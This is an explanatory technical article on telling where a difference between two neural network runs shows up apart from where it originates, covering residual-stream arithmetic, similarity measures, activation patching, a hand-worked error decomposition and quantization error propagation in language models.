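# When two networks or two runs differ at a layer: telling where a difference shows from what causes it

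## What a mismatch at a layer shows, and what it does not

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of steps called layers. Each layer takes the vector of numbers from the previous layer and computes a new one, using weights learned in training. The vector a layer produces is the network's hidden state at that layer, and one run from input to output is a forward pass. A language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has one hidden state per token at every layer.

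Researchers often run two forward passes and compare the hidden states layer by layer. They may compare a model with a compressed copy of itself, or one model's processing of a question with its processing of the same question full of typos. We call the undamaged pass the reference run and the other the altered run. Suppose the states stay close through layer 17 and differ plainly at layer 18. The cause may still be in an earlier layer. Layer 18 works on layer 17's output, so a small difference that arose at layer 3 could have grown until it became noticeable at layer 18.

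Most language models are transformers, in which this dependence takes a simple form. A transformer layer doesn't replace the hidden state. It adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: the sum of the token's initial vector (its embedding) and the outputs of all layers so far. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out the arithmetic. With $h_\ell$ for the state after layer $\ell$, the layer first computes an attention output $a_\ell$, which brings in information from other tokens, and then the output $m_\ell$ of a small feed-forward network that works on each token separately:

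$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell .$$

Call the part that the layer adds its update, $\Delta_\ell = a_\ell + m_\ell$. With a prime for the altered run, the mismatch after layer $\ell$ is then also a running total:

$$h'_\ell - h_\ell = (h'_0 - h_0) + \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} (\Delta'_j - \Delta_j).$$

Any difference that enters the sum stays in it unless a later layer cancels it. The difference is also part of the input to every later layer, so it can change what those layers add.

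In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) studied a difference whose origin they knew in advance. They attached adapters, small sets of extra trained weights, to a few neighbouring layers of a language model and left its other weights unchanged. Then they ran the adapted and original models on the same clean inputs. The hidden states were bit-for-bit identical before the adapted layers. The difference began at those layers and persisted at every later layer in all four models they measured. A mismatch at a later layer therefore did not mean that the layer's own weights had been changed.

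A mismatch does not necessarily grow from layer to layer. *Variable Bit-width Quantization* (2026) compares a small language model that stores its weights in very few bits with a full-precision reference. It converts the hidden state after each block (a layer, in this report's terms) into a next-token prediction. The gap was largest after the first block, where the top prediction differed from the reference at 71% of positions, and later blocks reduced it to 28%. The early figures need some caution because they come from applying an output stage meant for the final hidden state to intermediate ones.

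### Measuring a mismatch

Three measures are common. Cosine distance compares the directions of two vectors:

$$1 - \frac{h \cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}.$$

The measure ignores length, so a state and twice that state count as identical. Labiosa and colleagues average the states of all tokens before applying it, so differences that cancel out in the average are also lost.

Relative error divides the size of the difference by the size of the reference state:

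$$\frac{\|h' - h\|}{\|h\|}.$$

This ratio responds to differences in both length and direction. Some papers square it, as *JARQ* (2026), on a method for compressing models, does for the state after each block. The ratio doesn't show where in the vector the error is. A few coordinates, or channels, often carry most of a hidden state's magnitude, and they can dominate the ratio. In *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) took pairs of compressed models of different sizes and tested whether the model with the smaller internal error had also kept more of its benchmark performance. An error ratio pooled over all layers and channels gave the right order in 47.7% of pairs, no better than chance, while ratios taken from typical channels gave it in 88 to 89%.

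Centered kernel alignment (CKA) works on a whole set of inputs at once. Put the hidden states in a matrix $H$ with one row per input, subtract each column's mean, and do the same for the altered run's $H'$. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, give the linear version:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(H, H') = \frac{\|H'^{\top} H\|_F^2}{\|H^{\top} H\|_F \,\|H'^{\top} H'\|_F},$$

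where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and 1 means no mismatch. CKA ignores rotation and overall scale: if one network's states are a rotated and uniformly stretched copy of the other's, it equals exactly 1.

The three can disagree completely. The table gives their values for two-coordinate states when the altered run's states differ from the reference by the same simple change for every input.

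| Change to every hidden state | Cosine distance | Relative error | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the length | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A rotation by 90 degrees | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| One fixed vector added | varies | varies | 1 |

Whether CKA's invariance to rotation is useful depends on the comparison. Within one network, it can hide a change that ruins the network's output, because the next layer's weights fit the original coordinates and would produce quite different results if given rotated activations.

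A researcher can also compare the updates $\Delta_\ell$ instead of the accumulated states, mainly because accumulation by itself makes neighbouring states look alike. Gahtan and colleagues work out an idealized case in which every layer writes an update of the same typical size, uncorrelated with all the others. The CKA between the states after layers 20 and 21 is then 20/21, or about 0.95, although the two layers have written nothing in common. A high similarity between accumulated states is therefore weak evidence of what any one layer computes. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) accordingly tracks each update's size relative to the stream, $\|\Delta_\ell\| / \|h_{\ell-1}\|$, and its cosine with the stream, which is high when a layer mostly reinforces what is already there.

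Updates do not get rid of the inheritance problem, though. A layer computes its update from the state it receives, so an intact layer with a changed input will generally write a changed update. Csordás and colleagues measured this directly in Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on school mathematics problems. They ran a prompt normally, ran it again with one layer $s$ skipped, and recorded for every later layer $\ell$ how far its update had moved:

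$$\frac{\|\Delta_\ell - \Delta'_\ell\|}{\|\Delta_\ell\|}.$$

The later layers had the same weights in both runs, but their updates still changed, strongly when the skipped layer was in the first half of the network and much less when it was in the second. So the update at layer 18 can change even if nothing is wrong with layer 18.

### Three kinds of comparison

How much a mismatch can reveal about a layer depends on what differs between the two runs.

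**Two related networks, one input.** A quantized model is a copy whose weights take fewer bits, and a fine-tuned model is a copy that has had further training. In both cases layer 18 exists in two versions that compute slightly different functions, and it makes sense to ask what the difference between the versions contributes. The way to find out is to give both versions the same input. Any difference in their outputs is then the layer's local error. *JARQ* does this for the individual weight matrices inside a block, and separately reports the error when each model feeds the matrix its own input, which includes the effect of everything before it. (The next section splits a mismatch into its inherited and local parts with actual numbers.)

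When a single model processes a clean sentence and a misspelled one, every layer is the same function in both runs. Given the same input, a layer would return the same output, so its local error is zero by definition. The difference between the runs comes from the text. Layers can still change that difference as they pass it on. One may shrink it, while another may enlarge it or turn it in a direction that later layers respond to. Attention also moves information between tokens, so the state of the last token may be almost the same in both runs until some layer copies in information from the misspelled word. If you look only at the last token, the mismatch seems to start at that layer, but the layer has moved a difference that already existed two or three words earlier.

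If the two networks were trained separately, even the subtraction $h' - h$ may be meaningless. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream, along with every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Two networks could therefore compute the same function and still show a large relative error at every layer. Their activations may not even have the same number of coordinates.

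Comparing hidden states across networks requires some way to align them, because their coordinates and widths can differ. CKA avoids this problem by making a table for each network of how similar its hidden states are for every pair of inputs, then comparing the two tables (Khandait and Gerken, 2026, *From Layers to Networks*). Csordás and colleagues instead trained linear maps to predict the states of a deeper Qwen model from those of a shallower one, and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best. Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, tested whether an image's nearest neighbour in one vision model is also close to it in another. They also found that relative depth was the best guide, with large exceptions. In iGPT, a model trained to predict the next pixel, all layers were so similar that a given layer of another model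 matched them all about equally well.

After two networks are aligned, it is possible to claim that they differ at a layer. Claiming that the difference originates there is still awkward, because layer 18 of one network, for example, has no altered version in the other.

### Four claims in one sentence

When a quantized copy of a full-precision model gives a wrong answer, the statement "the models diverge at layer 18" can mean at least four different things.

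The statement that two networks or runs differ at layer 18 may be a *difference claim*, meaning that their hidden states differ there. A measurement is enough to support this claim if the researcher names the measure, the inputs and the token positions. "At layer 18" may mean that the mismatch first passes some threshold there or that it peaks there, and the two can happen at different layers.

Saying that two networks or runs differ at layer 18 may be an *origin claim*, meaning that layer 18's own computation produces the difference or a stated part of it. Supporting this claim requires running both versions of layer 18 on the same input. A sharp jump in the difference between layers 17 and 18 is not enough, since an accurate layer can amplify an error in its input.

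Another claim, the *effect claim*, is that the difference at layer 18 changes the output. The test is to remove or introduce the difference at that layer, recompute the rest of the network and see whether the answer changes. Where the difference came from doesn't matter for this claim. The size of the difference is a poor guide to its effect. Mahaut and Baroni describe two imaginary networks that sort images by shape and colour, one handling shape first and the other colour first. Their states are far apart midway through, but they reach the same representation at the end.

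Finally, someone who says that the models diverge at layer 18 may be proposing to fix layer 18. This is a *repair claim*, which says that changing the layer would remove the fault. The only direct evidence for it comes from making the change and testing the whole model again, with a test that measures the fault that matters. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) describes small corrections to the layer outputs of quantized models, meant to recover performance in languages other than English. In a Llama model, correcting only the half of the network that contained the worst errors improved next-token prediction more than correcting every layer. But on a multilingual knowledge test, correcting that half recovered only 9.5% of the lost accuracy, compared with 17% for correcting every layer. One reason the paper gives for such mixed results is that correcting a layer's output cannot undo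 corruption from earlier layers.

None of these claims implies the next. A layer can produce an error that later layers erase, so the origin claim is true and the effect claim is false. A layer can also pass on an inherited error that makes the answer wrong, without adding any error of its own.

### Activation patching

Activation patching is the standard intervention for testing claims about effects. It replaces a hidden state in one run with the state from another run and recomputes everything after it. Researchers also patch smaller pieces, such as one layer's attention output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the procedure with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the Louvre prompt and saves its internal values, then runs the Colosseum prompt, overwriting the values at one chosen place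 in the network with the saved ones. The experimenter then checks how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, and repeats the patched run for every place of interest.

When one run is treated as clean and the other as damaged, a state from either run can be put into the other. *Denoising* puts a clean state into the damaged run to test whether that is sufficient to restore the behaviour. *Noising* puts a damaged state into the clean run to test whether the behaviour breaks, which would show that the clean state was necessary to maintain it.

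Restoring a component in a damaged run and damaging it in a clean run can lead to opposite conclusions about whether it matters. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component C that works only if A and B both work. Restoring A alone in the damaged run has no effect because B is still damaged, but damaging A alone in the clean run makes the behaviour fail. If C needs only one of A or B, restoring A helps, while damaging A does no harm because B is still enough. A null result from only one of these tests is therefore weak evidence that a component is irrelevant.

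According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), successful patching shows that one component is sufficient to change the output, but others might be too. The paper recommends testing both directions, but treats this as only a practical step towards showing necessity, which concerns what would have happened on a particular input with other things held fixed.

The main limit on using a clean state to find where a difference began is that inserting it also undoes damage from earlier layers. A clean state taken from layer 18, for example, is the product of clean versions of all the layers before it. *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier (2026)* demonstrates this in a network that recognizes spoken words. In cases where an alteration had changed the network's decision, the experimenters restored the clean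 output at one of three places: the first processing stage, block 1 or block 2. Restoring any of the three brought back the original decision every time, with exactly the original scores. The experimenters had included these patches to check that the procedure worked, and the result was guaranteed, because the same remaining layers starting from a fully clean state must repeat the clean run. Since all three places pass the test, passing it cannot identify any one of them as the origin.

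Patching a single token or component is more informative, because the rest of the state stays damaged. Even then, the patched layer may have contributed little to the effect. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how language models recover from corrupted text, separated the part of a patch's effect that came through a layer's attention from the part that the residual stream carried past it. At corrupted positions in the first layer, most of the effect came through the residual stream.

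The interpretation changes slightly for a quantized model because the layers after the patch are quantized too. If inserting a full-precision state after layer 18 restores the correct answer, then the later layers' errors were not enough to cause the failure on their own, and something in the first eighteen layers was necessary for it. The patch does not show which of those eighteen layers were involved.

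## A three-layer network worked by hand

When both versions of a layer receive the reference input, the difference between their outputs is the layer's local error. Running the reference layer on the altered network's hidden state then shows how much of the mismatch came from earlier layers.

Write $F$ for the reference layer and $h$ for its input, and $F'$ and $h'$ for the altered layer and its input. The mismatch after the layer is then

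$$F'(h') - F(h) = \underbrace{F(h') - F(h)}_{\text{inherited error}} + \underbrace{F'(h) - F(h)}_{\text{local error}} + \underbrace{F'(h') - F(h') - F'(h) + F(h)}_{\text{interaction}} .$$

The inherited error comes from changing only the input, and the local error from changing only the layer. The interaction is the difference between the effect of making both changes together and the sum of their separate effects. All the terms on the right-hand side cancel except $F'(h')$ and one $-F(h)$, so the equation is exact for any layer, linear or not. Zhou and colleagues apply it to each block of a quantized language model.

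Suppose the layer only multiplies its input $h$ by a weight $w$, and the altered weight and input are $w + e$ and $h + d$. The inherited error is then $wd$, the local error is $eh$, and the interaction is $ed$, which is small when both changes are small.

### Two faults that nearly cancel

Take a network of three such layers, with a single number as its hidden state. The reference weights are 2, 3 and 1. The altered weights are 2.1, 3 and 0.95, so layer 1 is 5% too strong, layer 3 is 5% too weak and layer 2 is intact. For an input of 1, the states and errors are:

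| Layer | Reference state | Altered state | Mismatch | Inherited | Local | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 6.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 5.985 | −0.015 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.015 |

Layer 2 is the only layer with nothing wrong with it, but on a plot of the absolute mismatch it would look like the most likely cause. The mismatch triples to its peak there, then almost disappears at layer 3.

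Relative error works slightly better. It is 5% after layers 1 and 2, because layer 2 multiplies the state and the error by the same factor. It drops to 0.25% after layer 3, so a faulty layer still looks like the most accurate of the three. The other two measures from the previous section show no difference. Cosine distance is 0 at every layer because all the states are positive numbers. CKA is 1 at every layer because, over any set of varied inputs, the altered states are a scaled copy of the reference states.

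The local errors show that layers 1 and 3 each introduce an error and layer 2 does not. They don't show how much each error affects the output. Layer 3's local error is three times as large as layer 1's, but layer 2 triples layer 1's error before it reaches the output, so either fault alone would change the output by 0.3.

### Which input to use for the local error

The identity measures local error on the reference input $h$. One could equally well run both versions of the layer on $h'$, the input that the altered layer actually receives. At layer 3 that gives $5.985 - 6.3 = -0.315$ instead of $-0.3$. The local error now contains the interaction, and nothing is left over:

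$$F'(h') - F(h) = [F(h') - F(h)] + [F'(h') - F(h')].$$

Another exact split keeps the local error on $h$ and measures the inherited error through the altered layer. Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outliers*, write out both splits for quantized networks and warn that choosing one arbitrarily can cause "attribution bias". They average the two, following the Shapley principle, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. All of these accounts of layer 3 add up to the same −0.015:

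| What the researcher measures | Inherited | Local | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each change alone, from the reference | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.015 |
| Local error on the altered input | 0.3 | −0.315 | none left |
| Inherited error through the altered layer | 0.285 | −0.3 | none left |
| Average of the two orders | 0.2925 | −0.3075 | none left |

Here the choice moves only 0.015 from one column to another, but it can move the entire mismatch if the layer has a threshold. Suppose layer 3 instead subtracts 6.5 from its input and outputs zero if the result is negative, while its altered version subtracts 6.2. The reference layer outputs 0 for both 6 and 6.3, while the altered layer outputs 0 for 6 and 0.1 for 6.3. Measured from the reference, the inherited and local errors are both zero, and the interaction is the entire mismatch. Measuring local error on the altered input attributes the entire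 mismatch to layer 3, whereas measuring inherited error through the altered layer attributes it to the earlier layers.

Averaging would assign 0.05 to each side, which hides the fact that neither change had any effect alone. Keeping the interaction as a separate term avoids this. Whichever split a researcher prefers, a figure for "the error introduced at layer 3" is incomplete unless the researcher also states the input that produced it.

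Squaring the errors causes a different problem, because the squares don't add up to the squared mismatch. In the worked example, the inherited and local errors at layer 3 are each 5% of the reference state, or 0.0025 when squared. These squares sum to 0.005, which is 800 times the squared relative mismatch of 0.00000625. The difference is a cross term, which measures how far the errors point the same way or oppose each other. Zhou and colleagues note that this term can be negative and so can't serve as a share of the total. They instead report shares of the squared inherited, local and interaction terms. For layer 3 these would be about 50%, 50% and 0%, which doesn't show that the two errors nearly cancelled.

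Vlassis and colleagues keep the cross term but call it the interaction, which is a different quantity from the interaction in the identity above. Their term is large whenever the inherited and local errors strongly reinforce or oppose each other, even if each change has exactly the same effect with or without the other.

### Restoring a state, repairing a layer

We can test the effect claim with activation patching. We replace 6.3, the state after layer 2, with the reference value of 6 and run the altered layer 3 as usual. The output becomes $0.95 \times 6 = 5.7$. The patch increases the output error twentyfold, from 0.015 to 0.3.

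The difference after layer 2 affects the output, though an experimenter who scores patches by how much of the correct output they recover might conclude that it is harmless. It raises the altered network's output from 5.7 to 5.985, which happens to be towards the right answer. The opposite patch, which puts 6.3 into the reference run, raises the output from 6 to 6.3. These two shifts, 0.285 and 0.3, are the two versions of the inherited error in the table above. For a patch at the input to the last layer, the noising and denoising shifts differ by exactly the interaction.

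The result of a restoring patch also follows from the identity. Restoring a layer's reference input removes the inherited error and the interaction, leaving only the local error. The patch helps if that local error is smaller than the original mismatch. The same holds for a patch further back in the network if we treat all the layers after it as one large layer.

Repairs to the weights give equally awkward results:

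| Change to the altered network | Output | Size of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.985 | 0.015 |
| Layer 1 back to 2 | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| Layer 3 back to 1 | 6.3 | 0.3 |
| Layers 1 and 3 both back | 6 | 0 |
| Layer 2 from 3 to about 3.0075 | 6 | 0 |

Layers 1 and 3 each have a fault, and correcting either one alone makes the output much worse. Changing layer 2, which has no fault, fixes the output completely for every input, because this network only multiplies. So a successful repair doesn't prove that the repaired layer caused the error.

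These results depend on the signs of the errors. Had layer 3's weight been 1.05 instead of 0.95, the two faults would have reinforced each other and the output would have been 6.615. Restoring the state after layer 2 would then have cut the error from 0.615 to 0.3.

Guo (2026), in *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?*, gives an even smaller example of the same cancellation. Two layers each have a weight of 1, and rounding adds $\varepsilon$ to the first weight and subtracts $\varepsilon$ from the second. The output is $(1+\varepsilon)(1-\varepsilon) = 1 - \varepsilon^2$. Some quantization methods adjust the second weight before rounding it, to compensate for the error inherited from the first layer. Here, that raises the output error from $\varepsilon^2$ to $\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2$, or from 0.0025 to 0.0525 when $\varepsilon = 0.05$. When both rounding errors are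 $+\varepsilon$, the same compensation reduces the output error from 0.1025 to 0.0525.

Cancellation is unusually easy in a state with only one coordinate, because two errors must point in either the same direction or opposite directions. In a state with thousands of coordinates, two errors in random directions would be nearly perpendicular. Two perpendicular errors of size 0.3 combine to about 0.42, so removing either one reduces the total to 0.3. Cancellation as complete as in these examples would need closely related errors.

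### A large mismatch with no effect on the output

The example so far had two faults but only a small output error. A network can also have a large internal mismatch and no output error. If we change the reference weights from 2, 3 and 1 to 20, 0.3 and 1, the states become 20, 6 and 6. The relative error is 900% after layer 1, but after layer 2 it is zero for every input.

Layer 2 now has an inherited error of 54, a local error of −5.4 and an interaction of −48.6, which add up to zero. The interaction is no longer a small correction, because neither change was small. Restoring the reference state after layer 1 would break a network that was giving the right answer. The altered layer 2 would turn 2 into 0.6 instead of 6, because its new weight only suits the new scale of its input.

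The same trick works on vectors. Let a network compute $W_2 W_1 x$, with the hidden state $h = W_1 x$, and choose any invertible matrix $Q$. Replace $W_1$ by $Q W_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2 Q^{-1}$. The hidden state becomes $Qh$, but

$$W_2 Q^{-1} Q W_1 x = W_2 W_1 x ,$$

so the output stays the same. The rotated residual stream of the previous section is a case of this, with a rotation as $Q$.

Unlike a rotation, a general $Q$ can stretch some directions more than others, which can lower CKA. Suppose a hidden state has 100 uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance. Stretching one of them far enough lowers CKA to about 0.1, even though the next layer undoes the stretch completely.

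A measure could ignore every invertible $Q$. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) finds that such a measure gives the same result for any representation at least as wide as the number of inputs, so it can't distinguish between wide layers on a modest dataset. It also ignores how strongly the network uses each direction, so two networks could get a high score for agreeing only on directions in which their states barely vary.

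Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out exactly how much freedom a trained linear network with one hidden layer has to rearrange its hidden states like this. They assume that the loss is convex and differentiable (they use mean squared error) and that the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output. They describe every pair of weight matrices that reaches the minimum error on the training data. Their proofs don't assume anything about the structure of the data or how training found the solution.

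Most of this set allows almost any hidden representation. One demonstration used weights that solved a task about a hierarchy of items while the items' hidden states, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant. Even the similarities between pairs of items did not reflect the hierarchy. Changing only the output weights can also change a network's function while its hidden states stay the same.

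Fewer solutions remain if the weights must also be small. The first two layers of the worked example multiply the input by 6, and any weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ with $w_1 w_2 = 6$ will do. If $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ must be as small as possible, the weights must both be $\sqrt{6}$ or both be $-\sqrt{6}$, so only their shared sign is free. Braun and colleagues prove more generally that when the sum of the squared weights is minimal, the training data fix the hidden states up to rotation and reflection, and therefore fix how similar the hidden states of any two inputs are. The same is true if one minimizes the squared hidden states plus the squared output weights.

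Those smaller solutions are also the ones that best withstand random changes to the weights. If independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ hits $w_1$ and $w_2$, the expected squared output error for an input of 1 is

$$\sigma^2 (w_1^2 + w_2^2) + \sigma^4 .$$

For weights 2 and 3 the bracket is 13, and for 20 and 0.3 it is about 400. The two networks compute the same function, but for small noise the second has about 31 times the error. By contrast, robustness to input noise and good performance on new data constrain the hidden representation very little. Similar hidden states in two separately trained networks may therefore reflect a shared tendency toward robust, low-norm solutions as well as a shared function.

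The proofs do not extend to nonlinear networks. A common nonlinearity, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero, and a rotation placed before it generally can't be undone after it. But one can still reorder the neurons, scale a neuron's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down by the same factor, or duplicate a neuron and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, all while keeping the output exactly the same. Braun and colleagues used such changes to give a ReLU network trained on handwritten digits a very different pattern of similarities between inputs. They also made its hidden states for 1,024 training images form a picture of two elephants, though this second experiment preserved only the predicted digit for each training image.

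## Quantized language models: errors introduced at known places

Language models usually store each weight in 16 bits. Quantizing a model to 3 bits means rounding each weight to one of eight points on a grid. If the points are 0.1 apart, for example, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2.

Quantized models are useful for studying where a mismatch comes from, because the researcher knows the value of every weight before and after quantization and can run either version of a layer on any input. Rounding introduces errors in nearly every layer, so the researcher needs to measure how much error each layer adds and how later layers change it, rather than look for a single faulty layer.

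Quantizing models to the same number of bits can reduce accuracy much more in some than in others. Zhou and colleagues quantized Qwen3 language models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and measured how much of its above-chance benchmark accuracy each model kept. At 3 bits, the smallest kept 30.6% and the largest 87.9%. At 2 bits, none kept more than 8.4%. The small models might start with larger rounding errors, or their layers might amplify the errors more.

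Comparing the two models' hidden states layer by layer can't separate these explanations. In *Precision Highway for Ultra Low-Precision Quantization*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2018) rounded the activations (the values passed between layers) of an image classifier, ResNet-50, to 4 bits, but not its weights. The mismatch with the full-precision network grew with depth, which they called "accumulated quantization error". In *Effective Interplay Between Sparsity and Quantization*, Harma, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) set half the weights of OPT-125M, a small language model, to zero and quantized it. The error again grew with depth and peaked in the last layer. But in both studies, each layer of the compressed network received hidden states that already contained errors from earlier layers, so the last layer would show a large error even if it rounded very accurately.

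Park and colleagues also tried to keep some of the error from reaching later layers. A block in ResNet-50 computes $F(x)$ and adds it to its input $x$, much as a transformer layer adds to the residual stream. If the quantizer rounds $x$ first, with error $e$, the result is $F(x+e) + x + e$. They rounded only the copy of $x$ that goes into $F$, which gives $F(x+e) + x$. The mismatch then grew more slowly, and the accuracy of a 2-bit version of the network rose from 70.5% to 73.0%. This suggests that the inherited error was lowering accuracy, although both versions were trained further with quantization, which may account for some of the gain.

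### Crossing the two models at each block

Zhou and colleagues applied the previous section's identity at every block. They ran the full-precision hidden state through the quantized block to measure the local error, and the quantized model's hidden state through the full-precision block to measure the inherited error.

They then squared the size of each error and divided it by the squared size of the full-precision state at the same place. If $R_\ell$ is the squared relative error entering block $\ell$, the error leaving it is roughly

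$$R_{\ell+1} \approx G_\ell R_\ell + Q_\ell .$$

Here $Q_\ell$ is the squared relative local error. The propagation gain $G_\ell$ compares the inherited error after the full-precision block with the error before it:

$$G_\ell = \frac{\|F(h') - F(h)\|^2 \,/\, \|F(h)\|^2}{\|h' - h\|^2 \,/\, \|h\|^2} .$$

A block with a gain of 2 doubles the squared relative error it receives, and a block with a gain below 1 reduces it. A block can have a low gain without correcting any error. If it adds the same large vector to both hidden states, the difference between them stays the same size but becomes smaller relative to the hidden states.

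The following numbers are invented to show how the recurrence works:

| Block | Error in, $R$ | Gain, $G$ | Inherited, $GR$ | Local, $Q$ | Error out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 1.5 | 0.015 | 0.004 | 0.019 |
| 3 | 0.019 | 2 | 0.038 | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.040 | 0.9 | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.040 |

The error rises most at block 3, which has the smallest local error of the four. Block 1's local error of 0.010 passes through three gains and becomes $0.010 \times 1.5 \times 2 \times 0.9 = 0.027$, about two thirds of the final error. Block 3's own rounding contributes only 0.0018. (This accounting assumes that a block amplifies the errors from all earlier blocks equally. The measured gain only describes what happens to their total.)

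If another model has the same local errors but a gain of 1 at block 3, its final error is about 0.023 instead of 0.040. Two models with the same local rounding errors can therefore have quite different final errors.

Zhou and colleagues measured these quantities in the five Qwen3 models at 3 bits. They used GPTQ, a common method that rounds weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to offset earlier errors. Inherited error was the largest part in the early, middle and late thirds of every model. Local error was noticeable in the early layers and minor after that, and the interaction was mostly small.

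Most of the error late in a deep network would be inherited even without amplification. If every block added the same local error and every gain were 1, 95% of the error after block 20 would be inherited. The gains are therefore more informative than the shares of inherited error. In the middle layers of the smaller models, the gains stayed above 1 for many consecutive blocks, while in the larger models they stayed near or slightly below 1, apart from isolated peaks. The larger models also had smaller local errors in most layers, so both explanations for the small models' losses seem to be partly right.

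The recurrence leaves out the interaction and the cross terms, so it would fail badly in the hand-worked network, where two errors nearly cancelled. In the Qwen3 models, however, it closely followed the measured error when Zhou and colleagues iterated it from the first block using the measured gains and local errors. On a logarithmic scale, the fit had an $R^2$ of 0.98 for HellaSwag, a set of commonsense questions, and 0.92 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The gains came from the same runs, so the recurrence wasn't forecasting the error, but the close fit suggests that near-complete cancellation is uncommon in these models. The omitted terms still mattered at some layers, particularly in the 8-billion-parameter model on GSM8K.

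The size of a layer's local error depends on the text as well as on the weight errors. Suppose rounding changes a pair of weights from $(1, 1)$ to $(1.1, 1)$. An input of $(0, 1)$ gives 1 either way, while $(1, 0)$ gives 1.1 instead of 1. With the model and its rounding errors held fixed, local error was largest relative to the signal on GSM8K, mainly because the activations for those problems pointed more strongly in the directions that rounding had disturbed.

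### How well internal error predicts lost accuracy

Zhou and colleagues also ran the first section's pairwise test on quantized versions of the same model. When only the bit-width differed, the model with the smaller internal error also kept more accuracy in 98.3% of 177 pairs. This test is fairly easy, because fewer bits usually mean larger internal errors and worse answers. Counting the bits would probably order most of those pairs correctly too. They also left out pairs whose accuracy retention differed by less than one percentage point.

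When the quantization method differed but the bit-width was the same, agreement was 87 to 89%. As noted in the first section, ratios from typical channels did about as well across model sizes, but the pooled ratio did no better than chance.

These comparisons used the total mismatch between the hidden states, so they don't show whether inherited or local error caused the accuracy loss. They also don't show that either one did, because a larger model may have smaller internal errors and also be better able to reach the right answer despite them. Zhou and colleagues leave the causal role of both kinds of error to future work. Testing it would mean reducing one kind of error and measuring the model's performance again.

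### Compensating for inherited error

Some quantization methods do try to reduce inherited error, including quantization error propagation (QEP), which Arai and Ichikawa proposed in 2025. As Guo describes it, QEP quantizes layers in order and adjusts each layer's weights before rounding them, to bring the layer's output closer to the original despite its faulty input. If the reference input is 1 and the altered input is 1.1, full compensation divides the weight by 1.1 and then rounds it. A real layer has many inputs and one set of weights, so QEP uses a least-squares fit and usually can't remove all of the inherited error. A strength $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the correction to apply.

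Let $p$ be the inherited error that the fit can remove, and $b$ the error that the layer's own rounding then adds. Without compensation their sum is $p + b$. With compensation it is $(1-\alpha)p + b$. Guo shows that, for the same rounding error, compensation leaves the layer's output no worse exactly when

$$-2\langle p, b\rangle \le (2 - \alpha)\,\|p\|^2 .$$

The left side is positive only when the two errors point in opposing directions. Dividing by $2\|p\|^2$ gives a convenient ratio,

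$$r = \frac{-\langle p, b\rangle}{\|p\|^2} \le 1 - \frac{\alpha}{2} ,$$

where $r$ is the fraction of the inherited error that the rounding error happens to cancel. Full compensation helps, or at least does no harm, if $r$ is at most one half. At half strength the limit is three quarters. For an inherited error of 0.3, the sizes of the resulting errors are:

| Rounding error $b$ | Ratio $r$ | No compensation | Half strength | Full strength |
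|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.33 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| −0.1 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| −0.2 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| −0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.3 |

In the last row, the layer's output was correct until compensation removed the inherited error, which had been canceling out a rounding error.

Arai and Ichikawa had published a guarantee that rules out such cases. They claimed that, for any fixed set of rounding errors shared by the compensated and uncompensated networks, compensation never increases the output error (formally, an upper bound on it). Guo refutes this with the two-weight network described at the end of the hand-worked cancellation example. Arai and Ichikawa correctly prove that compensation shrinks the inherited error, but they then conclude that the combined error must shrink too, which doesn't follow when the errors partly cancel. The same network is a counterexample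 to a related claim that stronger compensation always reduces the output error further.

For linear networks with compensation strengths fixed in advance, Guo proves a weaker guarantee, that compensation doesn't increase the mean squared output error. The proof assumes that each rounding error averages to zero whatever happened in earlier layers, and that the errors' variances and correlations are fixed in advance and are the same with and without compensation. Errors can still cancel by chance in individual cases, but on average this doesn't outweigh the benefit of compensation. For one class of random linear networks with $L$ layers and very fine rounding, full compensation reduces the mean squared error by a factor of nearly $L$, because essentially only the last layer's rounding noise is left.

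With ReLU added, compensation can increase even the average error. In a two-layer example, the reference output is zero because the final ReLU sets a negative number to zero, but rounding noise sometimes pushes that number above zero. Compensation makes this happen less often, but the values that get through are larger, and the mean squared error rises from 0.0056 to 0.0082.

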